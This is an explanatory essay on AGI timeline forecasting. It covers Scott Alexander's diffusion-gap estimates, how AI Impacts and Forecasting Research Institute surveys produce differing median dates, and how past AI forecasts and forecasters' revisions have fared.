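In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap" between AGI's arrival and when AI actually does half of knowledge work. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than 10. He considers a 75% figure meaningless, because by then other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

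The 10-year estimate is based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. Alexander halves this because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did in nearly every way. He presents this rough adjustment as naive.

His main reason for a shorter gap is that AGI can do the work that made computers slow to adopt. A company that bought computers needed IT staff, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could supply all of these itself and train the employees. A company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start setting itself up the next.

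Regulation is his main reason the gap could be longer, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than 10 years. But he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years. He expects AI to start in jobs that need no official approval and build up a safety record there that persuades regulators to allow it in other jobs.

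The technology will also change while it spreads. Alexander's median estimate is that AI obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields will arrive only 4 years after AGI. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before AGI has finished spreading. Past adoption lags are a poor guide to that situation because no earlier technology could organise its own adoption.

### Revenue and productivity

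Astral Codex Ten points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' revenue did at the same stage. But revenue measures only what customers pay for AI, and they may not yet get much more done with it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI seldom speeds up the bottleneck in a job, because earlier technologies have already delivered much of the available gain in the tasks it helps with. In law and scientific research, competitors may use any time saved to outdo one another, with little benefit to society.

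An invented example shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of the work behind each software release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3) = 1.36.

Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 67%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and sell it. Greenblatt noticed something similar at Anthropic in 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the code but engineers reported only modest gains in speed.

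The bottleneck may not last, though, because a more capable AI could also do the testing and selling. Alexander counts the gap from the arrival of AGI, which his median puts in the future, so small gains before then would neither contradict nor support a short gap. Electricity had little measurable effect on factory productivity in 1899, and the large gains were still 20 years away. A better test would be how quickly employers hand work over to AI in an unregulated occupation where it can do the whole job.

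### From a feasibility date to a date for widespread use

Alexander's medians, 2034 and 10 years, add up to 2044. One way to check this is to split each of his forecasts into four equally likely cases and choose a typical value for each. Alexander gives no upper limits for the latest arrivals or the longer gaps, so the values of 2060 for the arrivals and 15 and 30 years for the gaps are guesses.

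| AGI arrives | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 6 years | Gap of 15 years | Gap of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2033 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 | 2060 |
| 2039 | 2040 | 2045 | 2054 | 2069 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2066 | 2075 | 2090 |

If the length of the gap is unrelated to when AGI arrives, all 16 dates are equally likely. Six of them come by 2044, so the chance of that is 38%. The eighth date is 2045 and the ninth is 2054, so the median is around 2050.

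As with the steps of a scenario, adding the medians gives a date that is too early, because a delay can be much longer than any time saved. Seven of the 16 combinations include the latest arrival or the longest gap, and all seven fall in 2044 or later, even when the other part is early. Making these extreme cases later still wouldn't move the median. The guess of 15 years matters more, since changing it to 12 moves the median to about 2048 and changing it to 20 moves it to about 2053.

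The two waits may be linked. If self-improving AI would both arrive early and install itself quickly, early arrivals would go with short gaps. In the extreme case, only the diagonal from 2028 to 2090 remains possible, and its middle date is 2045, almost the same as the simple sum. Alexander's reasons for expecting short waits tend to support this link. But companies and laws would be less prepared for AGI that comes early, which could lengthen the gap.

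Alexander also describes a modal scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. If the waits are independent, only four of the 16 dates in the table come before 2040.

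## What surveyed medians measure

Alexander's dates are one person's judgement, whereas a survey can pool the judgement of thousands. Newspapers usually reduce the result to a single year, as in "experts expect human-level AI by 2047". That year was calculated from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The same survey also yields 2040, 2057, 2073 and 2116, depending on which questions an analyst uses and how they combine the replies.

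### How AI Impacts got 2047

The respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 1,714 of them answered the question about HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth gamma curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The typical researcher therefore didn't necessarily name a date near 2047. An invented survey of three people shows what averaging does:

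| Chance of HLMI by | A | B | C | Average | Middle reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 70% | 20% | 2% | 31% | 20% |
| 2045 | 90% | 50% | 5% | 48% | 50% |
| 2055 | 97% | 75% | 12% | 61% | 75% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2046, close to B's median date. For later dates, A and B are almost sure that HLMI will have arrived, but C's doubts keep the average below 80% until the mid-2090s. The middle reply passes 80% in about 2066.

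### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts gave half of the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the matching numbers of years. It gave the other half numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. In principle both versions describe the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, sets out the raw replies about HLMI before any fitting or averaging:

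| Question | Median reply | Middle 70% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0 to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4 to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10 to 95% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. Those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer 20 years away. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for 40 years. Because the assignment was random, the gap comes from the wording rather than from differences between the groups.

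After fitting and averaging, one version gives a 50% date of 2040, 17 years away, and the other gives 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and got 2047.

The same thing happens with retail sales, a single, familiar job. Among people asked for the year when its automation would have a 50% chance of having happened, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Among people asked for the probability that it would happen by 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

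### Tasks or occupations

A different random group answered the question about FAOL, the full automation of labour, and their averaged curve reaches 50% only in 2116. The raw replies differ just as much from those about HLMI. In one version of the question, the median respondent put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away and a 10% chance 40 years away, which is not much less than the 50 years that the HLMI group gave for a 90% chance. In the other version, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years.

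In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers expect AI to surpass people at everything and then go unused for generations. We can't tell from the survey, because the median dates of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor come from different respondents.

The two groups also answered different questions before the main one. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, ahead of science and health care. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led respondents to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when the question mentioned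 occupations, or that they counted adoption despite being told not to.

Adamczewski finds that HLMI dates have received far more coverage than FAOL dates, so most readers see only the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Sources sometimes misstate the definition of HLMI as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the two results but describes HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The HLMI that the 2047 date refers to is much harder to reach, since it covers every task.

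### Other ways to combine the same replies

Adamczewski pools the replies about HLMI and FAOL into one forecast. He also changes the curves and the averaging.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. For most people the error is small, but in the worst cases the curve fits two points exactly and effectively leaves out the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1. The problem is that the fitting method treats an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%. Adamczewski uses curves that pass through all three points, though this hardly changes the combined result.

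How the respondents' curves are combined matters more. Averaging respondents' dates doesn't work because a few gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities has a subtler fault, which is that the result barely changes if a sceptic says 0.1% instead of 1%. If a second person says 10%, the averages are 5.05% and 5.5%. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which for two people means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. This gives 1.0% and 3.2%. But with this method a single respondent at exactly 0% makes the group's result 0%, and in almost every year many of the fitted curves are effectively at 0% or 100%.

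Adamczewski chooses the median, as in the last column of the three-person table. The median gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. If half of the respondents think HLMI is at least 50% likely by 2045, then that same half have a median date of 2045 or earlier.

| Replies and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
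|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figure for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The pooled forecast has 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. Combining two sets of replies that disagree should widen the range, but the median narrows it because it ignores how far the outlying replies are from the middle. This makes the group look surer than its members are. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the average, and rates its effect on the numbers as high. So 2073 is another defensible result from the same replies, but no better than 2047 as a measure of what experts think.

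He is much more confident that a summary should show how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

He also advises against reducing the survey to its 50% year unless there is no alternative. A one-sentence summary should give two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. An even shorter version could say that full automation will most likely become feasible between those years. With two dates, a reader can at least see that the wait might be 25 years or 80, but not how much the experts disagree. The reader could take "20% by 2048" for a view that most experts share, when a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

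### Four surveys since 2016

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of its questions matched those of the two earlier rounds. If the shared wording shifts the dates in the same direction in every round, the changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Wait | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | after 2121 |
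| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six conferences and journals instead of two, but this had no notable effect on opinion. The wording of the question doesn't explain the shift either. Even respondents given the wording that produces late dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, sooner than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues calculate for both wordings together in 2022.

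Yet 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents already expected most of these within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, their view of the distant goal seems to have changed more than their view of the steps towards it.

The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers in December 2024, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) shrank to 56 years, and AI Impacts still can't explain the gap.

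AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, when the replies were 21 months old. A headline from that autumn saying that researchers "now expect" HLMI by 2042 described their views before the events of 2025 and 2026. Todd found that experts underestimated progress in that period.

### The expert panel's AGI question

Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the panel said about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

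The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform an employee better than 90% of their peers on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same report gives another definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. AI could meet one definition years before the other.

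Panellists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's own heading says that experts expect AGI "by 2050", which drops the condition. To put it back, multiply each chance by 0.8:

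| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

As with the invented forecaster who gave "never" a 20% chance, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This date is approximate, partly because the panellist who gave the middle probability and the one who gave the middle year may be different people. For example, someone who expects AGI early if at all could have given it only a 50% chance of ever being developed.

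The panel's date of 2057 for AGI is 15 years later than the 2042 that researchers gave for HLMI, even though the panel answered more than a year after the researchers and its AGI needs no robots. The panel's AGI has to outdo very good professionals, but HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, so the definitions don't easily explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from who answered and what the panel had to predict.

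### Predicting what a panel will say

Asking about the panel's future opinion lets the institute reward panellists who forecast well, because anyone can count the panel's votes, while no instrument can detect AGI.

In the panel's first survey, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute then misreported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

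Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. All of them would know whether it had, so someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%. These answers don't show how likely either person thinks an eruption is.

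Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the approach as an established way to draw on the wisdom of a crowd, but agreed that the report hadn't explained it clearly. In December 2025, after titotal had also pressed the point, the institute reworded the result. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, so 80% is a probability, but it depends on the panel as well as the technology. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and 90% sure that most of the panel would then agree that it does, should answer 81%. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore be doubt about the panel rather than the technology. The forecast year also depends on the panel. Chen and colleagues already think AGI exists, other experts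 may deny it long after a system meets the definition, and nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2057.

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios, fearing that panellists would take the "slow" one as the least progress worth considering. Even in that scenario, AI could do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. Murphy answered that the panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

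Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100 to show how much wording can matter. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Murphy considers this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities, which seems fair. The distortions in questions about AI dates are much smaller.

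### Who answers

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and about 10% did in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who worry little about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but the opinions of the people who never replied are still unknown.

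A small difference in willingness to reply could matter. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2042. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, only a third of all the researchers invited hold it. If they were half as likely to reply, two-thirds do.

The direction of the sample's bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Portfolio reports the opposite worry from AI Impacts, whose survey probably reached too few staff at the leading AI companies because they publish less and less at the conferences it samples.

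Researchers' views seem to vary with where they work and where they studied. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff see systems that outsiders can't, but people who expect little from AI seldom choose to work at those companies. In 2023, survey respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

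Selection is probably even stronger in a survey of AI safety leaders. Many people enter that field because they expect powerful AI soon, so an early median among them partly reflects why they joined. They may also have thought about the question longer than most researchers have, and readers can't tell from the median alone how much each factor contributes.

A new sample and a looser definition can move the median by years, as a poll from October 2026 shows. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, says that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent is in the three-to-five-year group, which puts the median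 around 2030. Some of the difference from 2042 must reflect AI progress since December 2024, but we can't tell how much from the poll.

### The middle of a disagreement

AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so they share many of their mistakes, as forecasters who defer to one another do. By the formula used earlier for ten such forecasters, 1,714 replies are worth about ten independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and about two if the correlation is 0.5. Surveying thousands more people would barely change either figure.

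The 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents as the one before, which roughly halves the sampling error in its measure of average opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that their narrower margin of error reflects this larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers had come to agree.

Respondents disagree widely about full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that their curves gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0%, another near 100%, and few in between.

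In a hypothetical group split into two equal camps, one camp's median wait for human-level AI is 10 years and the other's is 80, and each person's forecast is lognormal with a σ of 0.5. The group's average probability reaches 50% after 28 years, a date that nobody in the group would choose. At that point, the early camp puts the probability that AI has arrived at 98%, and the late camp puts it at 2%.

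The date also depends heavily on the mix of respondents. The average reaches 50% after 16 years if the early camp makes up 60% of the group, but after 49 years if it makes up 40%. The median reply changes even more, from 10 years to 80. Inviting more people from company laboratories and fewer from universities could therefore shift a survey's headline date by decades without anyone changing their mind.

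Opinion about HLMI is less polarised, but researchers may not realise how widely it varies. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the middle 70% of forecasts for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

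## How past forecasts have fared

The only way to tell whether forecast dates deserve trust is to check old ones against events. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass his test 30% of the time, giving written answers that a judge couldn't tell from a person's. People have published dates for human-level AI ever since.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year with a 50% chance. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of all predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those predictions looked much like the rest.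 Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions. They found this unsurprising because experts do best when they get quick feedback, and nobody predicting human-level AI had received any.

They also tested the old joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dated AI's arrival to within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

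### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and they accepted the correction.

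Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the samples are tiny. Armstrong saw a tendency to name dates 10 to 25 years away, but only 36% of predictions fell in that range, which is weak clustering. In a cleaned version of the data, the median prediction was 30 years away. A lognormal curve with that median and a σ of 1 puts 29% of dates 10 to 25 years ahead and 18% more than 75 years ahead. With so few predictions, chance could easily explain the difference between 36% and 29%.

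The argument from failed predictions also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, three of the 10-year predictions have failed, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failures therefore skew toward short horizons, even though people's prediction habits never changed. If the failures have the same mix of horizons as the full set of predictions, habits probably did change.

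AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But when the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in that era, their median was 50 years, so the six may only show that people with exciting predictions were more likely to publicize them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* estimates that public statements give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

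Forecasters can predict the same wait for decades without ignoring events, just as the expected wait with the 20-sided die stays the same after each failed roll. But the old record does show that a single published date was nearly useless, because another equally qualified person had usually named one decades earlier or later. The median of the whole collection was 2030, which may yet prove about right, but only because errors in both directions cancelled out.

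### How two forecasters changed their minds

Old collections mostly contain one date per person. Kokotajlo and Lifland have left a much longer trail, which AI Futures Project has put together from their public statements and its own records:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
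| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040, and the group worked out 2070 as a plausible median from that. His November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return", so some of the twenty-year jump that year may come from a change of milestone.

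They cited both evidence and the influence of people around them. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people who worry about AI are disproportionately those who expect it soon. A year later he moved to 2050 after badly underestimating AI scores on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge respectively. He does not remember exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because of an argument that AI would need extra time to get from passing benchmarks to doing real work.

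The AI Futures Project moved both medians about a year and a half earlier in its April 2026 update because coding agents had improved faster than expected. After the November update by Lifland and colleagues, their medians should be close to the start of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Metaculus users' forecasts shifted in a similar way. In 2020 their median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2026 it was 2033, which was two years later than the median twelve months before. In spring 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, Metaculus showed August 2032. A pooled figure can also move because different people answer, even if no one changes their mind.

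### Which way should a forecast move next?

Anyone who expects to revise a probability upwards next year should revise it now. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, and an important test result is due. If a good result would raise the chance to 60%, and good and bad results are equally likely, a bad one has to lower it to 20%:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For such a forecaster, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, so the average change should be zero.

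This doesn't make moves up and down equally common, and it doesn't hold for median dates at all. Take the invented forecaster whose wait has a median of 10 years and a σ of 1. There is a 24% chance that AI arrives within five years. If it doesn't, and nothing else happens, the chance of arrival by year 10 falls from 50% to 34%. The average is unchanged:

24% × 100% + 76% × 34% = 50%.

But the forecaster is three times as likely to see the chance fall as rise. In the quiet case, the median also moves from year 10 to about year 13.6. Someone with a sensible forecast should therefore expect to announce small delays most of the time and, occasionally, a large move to an earlier date.

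Kokotajlo's delays look less embarrassing once the passage of time is taken into account. In December 2022 his median was about four and a half years away. If his curve had a σ of 1, three years without AGI or other news would have moved the median to early 2030. His actual median after those three years was December 2030, but he moved it unevenly, keeping it at 2027 for two years and then pushing it back three and a half years in the next twelve months.

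Lifland's five moves from 2060 to 2031 are harder to dismiss as random drift, since all were towards earlier dates. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, so the run is weak evidence that the moves were not random. A run can also appear in hindsight when a forecaster has done nothing wrong. Someone who gives each of ten research methods a 10% chance of success should end up at 100% for one and 0% for nine, and a person who looks back only at the method that worked will see a probability that kept rising.

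Showing that forecasters react too slowly would take many questions on which one revision predicted the next. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus users and surveyed researchers all moved their dates earlier between 2020 and 2023, but they were reacting to the same language models, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Since 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates later and then earlier again, which a reader of the earlier revisions wouldn't have predicted. These reversals don't prove good calibration either, because people who overreact to each new model also reverse themselves.

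The revisions of November 2026 were partly predictable from an earlier estimate by Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. But Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR estimated that the pace had doubled, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model.

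There was some reason to doubt Anthropic's claim of a speed-up, since the company was describing its own product. METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks, which made the claim more credible, but Anthropic then withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and that METR's findings were the largest single cause. If fuller data show a smaller speed-up, he should return to a later median.

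### Forecasts that came due in 2025

It is too early to score a median of 2030, but Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, has scored 421 people's year-ahead predictions for the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

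| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
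| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly accurately. Across the seven questions, their 80% intervals contained the result 77% of the time on average, although only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals.

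The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI released its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score on the benchmark from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the release and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion from the true starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

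### Who was too slow

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers a longer period and more kinds of forecaster. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
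| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | about 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI came close to that score more than three years early. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rise in a straight line. At the low end of a test, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero can be about to climb.

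The time-horizon forecasts went out of date while people were still making them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

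Superforecasters had done worst over a longer period too. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now been settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the chances they gave to what AI went on to do:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
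|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each column shows that the four results together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four results share a cause, the unexpected success of large language models. The results badly surprised the experts too.

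Forecasters underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. In the same tournament, both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In an earlier Metaculus contest with prize money, forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy.

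The heads of AI companies expected too much, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, as its authors' grading shows, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

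### The forecast for mathematics

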